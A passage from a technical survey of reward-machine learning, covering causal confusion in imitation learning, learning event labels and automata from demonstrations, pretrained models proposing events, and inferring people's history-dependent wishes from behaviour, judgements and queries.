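The third error also appears in imitation learning, in a different form. An imitator learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. Recordings of a driver might show the road through the windscreen and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator can predict most braking from the light alone. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that this imitator does well on recordings but badly on the road, because it brakes only if it is already braking. An imitator that cannot see the dashboard drives better because it has to learn to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

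A memory of past actions has the same effect as the light. Suppose a driver brakes once every 100 steps, for ten steps at a time. An imitator that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the two steps where the driver starts and stops braking, so it correctly predicts 98% of the actions in new recordings. When it drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake. This imitator is equivalent to a machine with two nodes, "was braking" and "was not braking", which track the previous action instead of the reason to brake.

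De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including a robot that hops and the video game *Pong*. Imitators with and without this extra input had almost no error on new recordings from the expert. When they controlled the simulation themselves, the imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In *Pong*, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

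They also cite a result by other researchers on driving in a realistic video game, where one imitator could see the car's recent positions and the other could not:

| Imitator | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The imitator with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often. The intervention and collision counts varied widely, and the 6.49 collisions had a standard deviation of 5.72. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse, though past positions reveal past actions.

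Later work found the problem in other kinds of learners. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that imitators given the previous action learned to copy it, which made every baseline fail. One baseline was GAIL, which trains an imitator to behave so that a classifier can't distinguish it from the expert. A method that plans ahead when choosing each action was much more robust. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a learner inferred the reward from human judgements of which of two runs was better. The learner misidentified the true reward even with many comparisons, and with every collection method the researchers tried.

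Methods that infer nodes from behaviour can learn the wrong memory when the recorded state leaves out what the demonstrator reacts to. Suppose the recordings contain the car's position and a label for braking, but not the pedestrian. At the same position, the driver brakes on some runs and not on others, and whether the driver was already braking predicts whether they brake now. By the lemma of Shehab and colleagues, histories with and without earlier braking must then lead to different nodes. The learner would add a memory of braking, although the driver reacts only to the pedestrian. The lemma assumes that the demonstrator's actions depend only on the state and the node, which is false here because the recorded state omits the pedestrian.

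### Remedies and the errors they address

| Remedy | Too few nodes | Too many nodes | Wrong event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or price on size | makes it worse if too strict | helps | no effect |
| Soft constraints | make it worse for rare events | help | no effect |
| Held-out traces | help if they include new kinds of run | help | no effect if the same policy produced them |
| Varied environments | help if they separate the events | help if the extra nodes fit only one map | help if they separate the events |
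| Interventions | help | help | help |

Held-out traces, which the designer sets aside to test the finished machine, are good for detecting surplus nodes. A machine that counts deliveries because their rewards vary will mispredict the next run. But the door machine passes the same test perfectly, because the robot behaves the same way in the held-out runs as in the others. The test does even worse for *Pong* and driving, where the imitator with the lower error on held-out recordings performed worse at the task itself.

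Adding environments helps only if they differ in ways that rule out the wrong tables. Suppose the designer adds records from a second building, which has no doorway. The door machine predicts no reward for any delivery there, so the learner can reject it. But one of the other four wrong tables, in which a cup and a doorway each lead to u₁, still fits the records. It fits those from the second building because there are no doorways, and those from the first because the robot always continues to the coffee. A third building with a doorway in front of the office would rule it out, because the robot would pass a doorway on every office visit, including visits without coffee, which earn no reward. The layout would provide this evidence without any change in the robot's behavior.

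An intervention produces the evidence directly. In the car example, someone could switch the brake light on or off and observe that the driver's braking doesn't change. De Haan and colleagues automate such tests. They train one neural network on the demonstrations while hiding randomly chosen inputs from it, so that it learns a policy for every possible subset of inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. They then choose between the policies in one of two ways:

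- They run a mixture of the policies, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.
- They run the policies in the environment and see which inputs go with high rewards.

They report that the first way needs orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. The coffee robot would need only one question, about where to go from the middle cell if it has passed the doorway but has no coffee.

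The first way needs an expert who is available to answer, and de Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a learner gets into. The second needs a reward signal and an environment where a wrong policy can't do serious harm.

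## What if nobody has named the events that matter?

Most of the learners above start from labels that a designer has chosen, and those labels determine much of what the learner can remember. A machine reads only labels, so two runs with the same labels always lead to the same node. By using c, o and n in the three-cell office, the designer has already decided that the coffee machine and the office may matter and that the corridor does not. In the kitchen example, the learner could tie its memory to the doorway only because the doorway had a label. Without that label, the learner would have tied its memory to the coffee machine, given the same records.

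A missing label can also produce the wrong memory. Suppose the designer overlooks the coffee machine in the three-cell office and labels its cell n, like the corridor. Between two office visits, the robot then reads one n if it only steps out and back in, and at least three if it fetches coffee. A three-node state machine can count these labels and reward an office visit after two or more. It gets every reward right, but it tracks how long the robot has been away, not whether it has fetched coffee.

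If the corridor had two cells, a robot could pace up and down it for five steps and read the same labels as a robot that fetched coffee. Both would read n five times, then o. The pacing robot would earn 0 and the other 1, so no machine that reads only n and o could fit both runs. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the general requirement that the labels must preserve enough of each history to determine the rewards and the end of the episode.

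### Labels and transitions as joint unknowns

Shehab and colleagues drop the list of labels in their 2026 paper. The input to their learner describes how the environment behaves and how the demonstrator acts in each state after every path up to some length, where a path is the sequence of states visited so far. It includes no rewards, nodes or labels. As before, two paths form a negative example if the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after one path than after the other.

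The satisfiability problem now has two kinds of variable. Some record which node each label leads to from each node, and the others record which label each state has. The solver looks for values that meet the following conditions:

- Each label leads from each node to exactly one node.
- Each state has exactly one label.
- The first state has label 1, which removes some solutions that differ only in the names of the labels.
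- The two paths of every negative example end at different nodes.
- Optionally, the machine is non-stuttering, so that repeating a label changes nothing.

To trace a path, the formula needs a transition matrix for each state. Let B_p be the matrix for label p from the version with known labels, and let l(p, s) be true if state s has label p. Then the matrix for state s is

M_s = (B₁ ∧ l(1, s)) ∨ (B₂ ∧ l(2, s)) ∨ …

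Only one l(p, s) is true for each state, so M_s is a copy of the matrix for that state's label, and the formula can trace paths with these copies as before.

In the three-cell office, with two nodes and three labels, there are 576 candidates: 64 transition tables times nine ways to label the two end cells, with the middle cell's label fixed at 1. The six negative examples from the office rule out all but four candidates, and the non-stuttering rule leaves two. Both are the coffee machine, and they differ only in which label means coffee and which means office. The learner has inferred from behaviour alone that the two end cells matter and that they have different effects.

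With only two labels, no two-node machine works, because the three cells have to change the node in three different ways. But the three-node machine that counts steps away from the office satisfies all six negative examples with two labels. Nodes can therefore replace labels, and vice versa, so which machine is smallest depends on which of the two the designer counts. If the task allows the non-stuttering rule, that rule excludes the step counter.

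Shehab and colleagues prove that paths of length |S| · k² suffice for |S| states and machines with at most k nodes, the same length as when the labels are known. Unknown labels don't increase this length because each state has a fixed label under both the true labelling and the learned one, so the proof still has to track only the state and a node of each machine.

### Choosing which paths to ask about

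In the patrol task, where the bound is 256 steps, there are 382,000 paths and about 414 million negative examples even at length 9, and most of these only repeat distinctions that others have already made. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the learner choose which longer paths to ask about:

1. The learner solves the problem with all paths up to a short length and samples some of the remaining candidates, for example 100.
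2. For each sampled candidate, it searches at random for pairs of paths that are one step longer, end in the same state, and lead to the same node under that candidate. It collects up to 10,000 pairs.
3. For each pair, it counts how many of the sampled candidates lead the two paths to the same node and how many lead them to different nodes. The smaller count is the pair's score, so an even split scores highest.
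4. It looks up how the demonstrator acts after the paths in the 250 highest-scoring pairs. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two paths of a pair, the pair becomes a negative example.
5. It adds the new negative examples to the formula, solves it again, and moves on to longer paths until only renamings of one machine remain.

If a pair of paths splits 100 candidates evenly and the demonstrator acts differently after one than after the other, 50 candidates drop out. If the demonstrator acts the same way after both, none do, because a demonstrator can act the same way at two different nodes. The score doesn't include how likely the demonstrator is to act differently, so a query with a perfect score may still eliminate no candidates.

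In the patrol task, the exhaustive method found 36 solutions at length 9. All of them are the true machine with the true grouping of cells, since three of the four nodes and three of the four labels can exchange names in 6 · 6 ways. When the learner knew the labels, length 6 was enough, but without them 1,152 candidates remain at that length. The active method started from those candidates and went on to length 13:

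| | Exhaustive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Length of paths | 9 | 13 |
| Paths stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

With 200 sampled candidates per round, 96.6% of 30 trials had reached the 36 true solutions by length 13, compared with 83.3% when 100 were sampled. When the learner asked about random pairs instead, 378 candidates remained on average.

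The solver does not need all 414 million negative examples. It still found the right answer when Shehab and colleagues gave it a random sample of 5,000 for each of the 16 final cells, or at most 80,000 in all. The active method saves memory and solving time. It took longer than the exhaustive method to find negative examples (1,128 seconds against 27) but less time to solve the formula (2,417 seconds against 7,159).

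In a second task, the robot repeatedly carries goods from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. At length 9, the learner recovered the true machine and correctly sorted the 16 cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else. The active method started at length 3 with more than 150,000 candidates and kept 10,000 of them. With 100 sampled candidates, all 15 trials reached the true solution by length 12. Random pairs had produced no useful constraints by length 20.

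These results depend on limits that the designer sets. The search in the patrol task must have allowed exactly four labels, because a spare label would have produced more than the 36 solutions found. A designer who doesn't know the right number can allow one label per state, which is always enough, but then nothing forces the solver to group cells.

The method also needs a small, discrete environment and the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after any path the learner picks. With a real demonstrator, the learner would have to estimate these probabilities. Seven rounds of 250 pairs involve up to 3,500 paths. The earlier statistical test requires 80 visits per path when the action probabilities differ by 0.8, so the learner would need up to 280,000 observed choices, plus those for the initial paths. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundational step and leave finite data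 and richer environments for later.

### Learners that also see rewards

Shehab and colleagues call their framework the first to learn both the labels and the machine from scratch using only state-based traces. Earlier methods did not need a list of labels either, but they used other data. Baert and colleagues, for example, derived labels by clustering video frames of demonstrations.

*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) starts from reward conflicts, in which the same step (state, action and next state) earns different rewards on two occasions. An integer program assigns a node of a machine to every recorded moment so that no conflict remains and the same step from the same node always has the same result. The search begins with two nodes, adds more if necessary, and favors machines with few transitions between different nodes. The steps that change the node, called hidden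 triggers, take the place of labels.

In the three-cell office, the step from the middle cell to the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. Four equally small machines resolve this conflict. The memory can switch on when the robot either reaches or leaves the coffee machine, and can switch off when it either reaches or leaves the office. All four machines give the same rewards in this three-cell office. A designer who had labelled only arrivals would have excluded three of them in advance.

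Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, treat the node as the hidden part of a random process. The agent explores at random and records states and rewards, and the Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the product process from these records. The algorithm starts with one copy of the environment's transition table per node and a small probability of moving between copies. It then alternates between calculating how probable each node was at each step under the current model and re-estimating the model from those probabilities.

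The method uses the labels only afterwards. If two transitions from the same pair of state and node have the same label, they must lead to the same node, so the method merges their destinations until it has a deterministic automaton. Then it tests each label in turn and drops it if the automaton still classifies every recorded run correctly when that label has no effect.

This step can identify irrelevant events among those named, but it cannot discover an event that nobody named. It can also remove an event the task requires. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, it would remove the coffee label even if the task requires coffee. Abate and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can verify from the product process that a learned automaton is the true one.

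*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that knows the names of the labels but not where they hold. The agent keeps a probability for each label in each state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. It treats a label as true wherever the probability is at least 0.5 and runs JIRP with the resulting labels. Once the probabilities have moved far enough from those in use, it discards its machine, value tables and stored traces, and starts again with the new labels.

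A neural network can also learn what the labels look like. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, assume that the designer knows the automaton but has no labelling function. A network turns each observation into a probability p_ℓ for every label ℓ. If q_u is the probability of being at node u, and T_ℓ(u, u′) is 1 when ℓ leads from u to u′ and 0 otherwise, the next node is u′ with probability

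Σ p_ℓ q_u T_ℓ(u, u′),

where the sum runs over all labels and nodes. Suppose the network takes the coffee cell for c with probability 0.8 and for n with probability 0.2. A robot that goes there and then to the office is at u₁ with probability 0.8, so the model expects the reward with the same probability. When the reward arrives, training raises the 0.8. The rewards can teach the network only those distinctions that the task makes. If the task is to visit two rooms in either order, exchanging their labels changes no reward.

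Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the transitions and outputs in the same way. They start with soft probabilities and use a temperature setting to push them towards 0 and 1. The same unexpected reward could now also mean that n leads to u₁. They trained agents on tasks such as visiting items in a given order, from either coordinates or 64×64-pixel images. The method's advantage was largest on tasks with items to avoid, probably because each violation brings an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 nodes instead of 5 made little difference to the reward. They report training rewards, which don't show whether the learned automaton matches the task.

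The methods differ in what the designer has to supply:

| Method | Inputs besides rewards | Guarantee | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde and Santos | states and actions | the learned process is a suitable proxy for maximising expected reward | recovered hidden machines in the office world |
| Abate and colleagues | states, labels, an upper bound on nodes | a model that no run can tell from the true one, if the estimate reaches the true maximum of the likelihood | a five-node automaton on a 5 by 5 grid; a satisfiability-based learner ran out of time on five nodes even on a 3 by 3 grid |
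| Verginis and colleagues | states, label names, sensor readings | an equivalent machine and a successful policy in the limit, if the label estimates become more likely right than wrong and episodes are long enough | outperformed a version that never updated its label estimates |
| Umili and colleagues | raw observations, the automaton | none for the learned labels, but a test of whether the task can determine them | outperformed deep learning methods that cannot use the automaton |
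| Dewidar and Umili | raw observations, the number of labels | none | more reward than recurrent networks on most tasks |

The methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, which need no labels, did as well as existing ones that receive them.

### Events proposed by pretrained models

If somebody can describe the task in words, a pretrained model can propose the events. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model GPT-4o a task description and a picture of the environment. One copy of the model writes a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and an instruction for each node, such as "pick up the blue key". Another copy criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what the agent learns about blue keys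 also helps with red ones.

The agent solved three long key-and-door tasks on which no baseline made progress. In a Minecraft-like world where only a diamond earns a reward, it consistently collected the wood, stone and iron it needed and then the diamond. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that the rewards from a well-designed machine leave the optimal policy unchanged, but this doesn't protect against a machine that misrepresents the task.

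The code in ARM-FM needs access to the environment's internals, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to decide which events hold in each image. A language model derives the events from the descriptions of all the tasks, then writes a machine for each task. In all 120 runs over twelve tasks, it found every event the tasks required. In 114 of those runs, its machine gave the same outputs as an expert's on every label sequence, and in the other six the machine was malformed.

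Descriptions such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box" already name the events and their order. The models translate the description and recognise the events, but whoever writes the description has to know what the reward depends on. The approach therefore suits a designer who can state the task but cannot program it, and is little help to one who has only recordings.

Parac and colleagues then trained policies with the labels from the vision-language model. They used the expert's events and machines, so the success rates test the labels rather than the whole chain. The policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes on three of the four grid tasks and completed as many rounds as the ideal on the fourth, which repeats. They succeeded in 53% to 98% of episodes on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, and in 56% to 93% on four tasks in a 3D world. The baselines, including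 one that asked the same vision-language model whether the whole task was complete, had no machine and did worse on every task.

A smaller test shows why these baselines struggle. The researchers asked the model to estimate progress on the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from shuffled frames. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers used the model's own labels to split each run at the triangle and estimated progress separately in each part.

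The agent keeps a probability for each node, as in Prob-IRM, rather than relying on any single label. It also uses physical constraints, such as that a locked drawer cannot open. On the task of closing and locking a drawer and a window, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 16% for an agent that treated every label as correct. With true labels, the rate was 97%. This task is the only one that requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the events that the vision-language model labels least reliably. The method also needs the model's error rates for each event, which Parac and colleagues estimated from trajectories with correct labels, so somebody still has to label some of the data.

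## What can be recovered of a person's history-dependent wishes?

People's wishes often depend on the past, such as wanting to keep their promises, to get consent before they act, and never to break certain rules. A reward machine can represent all of these with nodes for an outstanding promise, consent, or a broken rule. A learner has to infer the right machine from what people do and say.

In most of the tests described so far, the demonstrator was a program acting on a known machine. People are harder subjects because they seldom do what they think is wrong, and their behaviour has causes besides their wishes.

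### What careful people do not show

By the lemma of Shehab and colleagues, behaviour is evidence for separate nodes only if the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two histories. For example, a photographer might ask every stranger for consent before taking a picture. Asking takes time, so someone who cared only about pictures would skip it. If the photographer acts competently, the recordings show that consent matters to them. But if they take only one picture of each stranger, the recordings don't show whether consent covers one picture or any number. They also don't show what the photographer would do after taking a picture without consent, such as delete it, apologise or carry on, because the photographer never takes one.

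A prohibition leaves even less evidence, because obeying it takes no visible action. Someone who never enters a room may think it is off limits or may have no reason to go there. Violations would help, but they are rare. A person who accidentally breaks a rule once in 500 occasions has a 13% chance of breaking it at least once in 71 recordings.

Behaviour also reflects what people can remember. Suppose someone wants to return three borrowed books but forgets one. A learner that infers the nodes from behaviour will find a memory for only two books. If the person keeps a diary and the recorded state includes its pages, the learner may find no memory at all, because the person acts on the current page. In both cases the person wants to return all three books, so neither result describes the wish.

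### The same wish in two houses

A small example shows how little a careful person's behaviour can reveal. A person waters a neighbour's plants and wants to respect the neighbour's request to stay out of the study. A robot will take over the job and has recordings of the person's visits. The labels are s for entering the study, t for telling the neighbour about it, and w for watering the plants, which ends the visit. Every action costs 0.1, and an entry costs another 1. Three machines differ only in what happens after an entry:

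- Under the one-off machine, watering still earns 1.
- Under the repair machine, watering earns 1 only if the person has told the neighbour since the entry.
- Under the ruin machine, watering earns nothing for the rest of the visit.

In the first house, the plants are in the kitchen and the study door is closed. The best plan under all three machines is to water the plants at once, for a total of 0.9, so every recording consists of the single label w. The odds between the machines therefore stay at their prior values, however many visits the robot sees. A learner that looks for a minimal machine returns the one-off machine, which needs only one node.

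In the second house, the plants stand at the end of a dark hallway, and one visit in fifty begins with a wrong turn into the study. The table gives the value of each possible plan after that mistake:

| Plan | One-off | Repair | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water at once | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Tell the neighbour, then water | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each machine has a different best plan. A robot that learned the one-off machine in the first house will water the plants and not mention the mistake. If the repair machine is the right one, the robot gets −0.1 when it could have got 0.8.

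Recordings from the second house could settle the question, because they would show what a person does after making the mistake. A designer would need 149 recorded visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A house with a shortcut through the study would test the prohibition itself. If the way round takes three more actions and the person still chooses it, entering the study must be bad enough for them to outweigh the 0.3 they would save. That choice would not show whether they mind entering the study or the consequences of entering it.

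### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Rewards without memory are also ambiguous, but much of that ambiguity is harmless. The arbitrary value function in the theorem of Cao and colleagues shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

If we know the full policy of a demonstrator with the entropy bonus, only one other ambiguity remains. When an action can have several outcomes, the designer can shift reward between them without changing the average. Suppose a person has promised to phone a friend and the line works half the time. A reward of 1 for getting through and a reward of 0.5 for dialling have the same average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the line works only one time in ten, the first reward averages 0.1 per attempt and the second still averages 0.5, so the two can lead to different behaviour.

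These results assume that the learner knows the list of states and that the demonstrator tries every action in each. With a history-dependent reward, the learner needs to see every action in every state after each relevantly different history, and it doesn't know in advance which histories those are. The three machines in the plant example give the same rewards on every visit without an entry but different rewards for something the person never did, so they are not reshaped versions of one reward.

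### A habit mistaken for a rule

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), six participants set a dinner table 71 times in all while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The rules were to keep away from the centrepiece, to place every piece the meal required, and to put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order.

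The researchers gave the learner a list of events, such as "the fork is in its place". The learner looked for a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause required that something always hold, that something eventually happen, or that one thing happen before another. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one satisfies the formula. The likelihood therefore doubles with each clause that a demonstration satisfies, which favours strict formulas. To allow for mistakes, the researchers made one violation cancel the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

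Under one of the two priors tested, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With all 71 demonstrations, however, the most probable formula contained an extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, and under the researchers' setting they cancel 16 of the 67 that satisfied it, so the rule still has strong support. Some of the 67 may have satisfied it trivially, because a table without a spoon can't break it.

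Extra ordering rules can cause mistakes when a piece is missing. If a robot has learned to place the fork before the spoon and the fork is in the dishwasher, it will leave out the spoon as well. Shah and colleagues consider such rules harmless because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly, but that is true only when all the pieces are at hand.

The three forms of clause also limit which wishes the learner can find. Once a run breaks an "always" clause, nothing later can make it acceptable. In the plant example, the formulas could express the ruin machine but not the repair machine.

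The method can also learn from runs that someone has marked unacceptable, but these give little information about which rule was broken. A formula with N clauses can fail in 2^N − 1 ways, so a rejected run hardly affects the comparison between two long formulas that both reject it.

### Judgements of whole runs

When a person judges runs, a program can produce them, so the learner can see a rule broken without the person having to break it. For example, the robot might enter the study and then water the plants. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give the learner only the total reward for each run. The learner has to work out the reward at each step and the memory it depends on. It does this by fitting a recurrent neural network, whose memory consists of two numbers, so that the predicted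 rewards add up to the given totals.

In one of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but only after it has collected a key from another zone. The recorded state contains only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted total rewards with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the version of the recurrent model that performed best overall. Agents given the recurrent model's rewards and memory performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and memory, and in two tasks they did better.

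The network's memory separated runs with the key from runs without it. It also separated runs by the agent's horizontal position, which reflected where the agent had started and did not affect the reward. Learned machines can also have this kind of spurious memory.

A program, rather than people, computed the totals from the true reward. Early and colleagues list three ways in which human labels would differ: people prefer comparisons to numbers, label fewer runs, and make mistakes. The researchers tested only the effect of mistakes, by swapping labels between runs. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model did as badly as the memoryless model did with no labels swapped.

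Human ratings may also depend on history because of how people judge experiences rather than what they want. Psychologists have found that people rate an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. If a robot breaks a promise in the morning but the day ends pleasantly, the person may rate the day highly, and the learner may infer a wish for pleasant endings. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden memory lies in the environment or in the evaluator's mind. They leave open whether an agent should maximise ratings that include such a bias.

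The human judgements in *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) came from the researchers themselves. They watched pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip that better served the task. They made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset, which in most cases took ten minutes or less.

The usual model of such choices adds up the rewards for the steps in each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Kim and colleagues let each step's reward depend on everything earlier in the clip and give some steps more weight than others. They trained agents on recorded data using the rewards from each model. In the first two rows of the table, a score of 100 corresponds to an expert, and the last row gives success rates in percent.

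| Tasks | True reward | Memoryless model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain in the maze may have little to do with whether human judgements depend on the past. The model that sees the history had a similar advantage when a program made the choices by adding up memoryless rewards, scoring 50.0 in the maze against 26.3 for the memoryless model. Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing the history lets a model produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

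Teaching a hopping robot to do a double backflip was a better test of memory, because the reward has to keep track of the number of rotations. The robot learned this from 300 comparisons, while an agent with a memoryless reward model failed. The method still covers only a short memory, because nothing that happened before a three-second clip can affect the choice. It could not, for example, find a wish about a promise made an hour earlier.

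The program that simulated a human judge often chose differently from the researchers. In one pair of clips, it preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, even though that robot had flipped over, while the researchers preferred the other. Tests with simulated judges can therefore be misleading about real ones, which also weakens the evidence from the key task.

### Questions about chosen histories

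A learner can ask about a suitable run instead of waiting for one. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, the teacher compares the final rewards of two label sequences, and the L* table holds unknowns instead of rewards. Each answer adds an equation or an inequality between the unknowns. The algorithm merges equal unknowns, builds the nodes as L* does, and uses a solver to choose numbers that satisfy the inequalities.

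Two questions of this kind distinguish the three machines in the plant example. The first is whether watering is worth more after "entered, told" than after "entered" alone. The second is whether watering is worth more with no entry than after "entered, told".

| Machine | Telling makes watering worth more? | No entry better than entering and telling? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | no, equal | no, equal |
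| Repair | yes | no, equal |
| Ruin | no, equal | yes |

The person can answer both without ever entering the study. But they have to judge the last step of each sequence and leave out how they feel about the entry itself, which a person with a bias towards endings may find hard.

Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the rewards, so the learner starts with a list of possible rewards. Whenever the teacher rejects a proposed machine, the learner receives a counterexample and its true reward. If the true machine attaches rewards to its n nodes and there are r possible rewards, the learner proposes at most n + r − 1 machines. The coffee task needs three nodes in such a machine and has two rewards, so the learner proposes at most four. With three labels and counterexamples of at most three steps, the teacher has to rank at most 180 sequences.

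A teacher can check a machine on a sample of sequences, but not on every possible one. To have 95% confidence that the final machine errs on at most 5% of sequences, they need to check 74 for the first proposal, with the number rising by about 14 for each later proposal. The guarantee applies only to sequences like those in the sample. If the sample came from visits to the second house, a machine that was wrong after every mistaken entry would err on only 2% of visits, which is within the tolerance, so it could pass the check.

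In tests on 14 tasks in an office grid and a Minecraft-like grid, the version of the algorithm with exact checks always found the right machine, and the version with samples did so more often as the samples grew. The teacher was a program that never contradicted itself. The proofs also assume consistent answers, which a person ranking 180 sequences is unlikely to give.

### Acting under several machines

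The last option is to keep every machine that fits the data and choose an act that does reasonably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work this out for rewards without memory. They note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and act as if it were the true one. Their alternative takes three steps:

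1. Translate every piece of feedback into a constraint on the reward, and keep all rewards that satisfy the constraints. The feedback can combine demonstrations and comparisons.
2. For each possible choice, calculate how much it would lose under each remaining reward. If the choice is a policy for a new environment, the loss is the difference between the best achievable return and the return of that policy.
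3. Make the choice whose largest loss is smallest. This loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose.

The same rule works for the three machines after a mistaken entry in the second house. The losses follow from the values in the earlier table:

| Plan | One-off | Repair | Ruin | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water at once | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tell the neighbour, then water | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
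| Go home | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Telling the neighbour first is the best single plan, although it is best under only one of the machines. A robot that may choose among the plans at random can do slightly better on average. If it tells the neighbour first 80% of the time and follows each of the other plans 10% of the time, its expected loss is 0.17 under every machine.

The result depends on which machines are on the list. Suppose the designer adds a fourth, under which an entry has no later consequences but the person hates to bother the neighbour, so telling the neighbour carries an extra penalty of 1. This machine fits the recordings from the first house as well as the others do. Telling the neighbour would now lose 1.1 in the worst case, while watering at once and going home would still lose at most 0.9 each. The robot should therefore no longer tell the neighbour.

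With no limit on the candidates, the rule stops being useful. For every plan after an unseen event, some machine fits the recordings and rewards only a different plan, so all plans have the same worst case. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this in part because their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on a known list of states, actions and time steps. Limiting the number of nodes does something similar for machines, as does using a prior if the designer drops the candidates it makes very improbable. Either one adds an assumption about the person that the recordings don't support.

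Comparing largest losses also shows when a question is worth asking. If the robot asks what to do after a mistaken entry, gets a reliable answer and follows the best plan, it loses only the penalty for asking, whichever machine is right. With the three original machines, asking is therefore better than the best random mixture whenever that penalty is below 0.17. A designer who has thought of the mistake can ask the question before the robot enters the second house.
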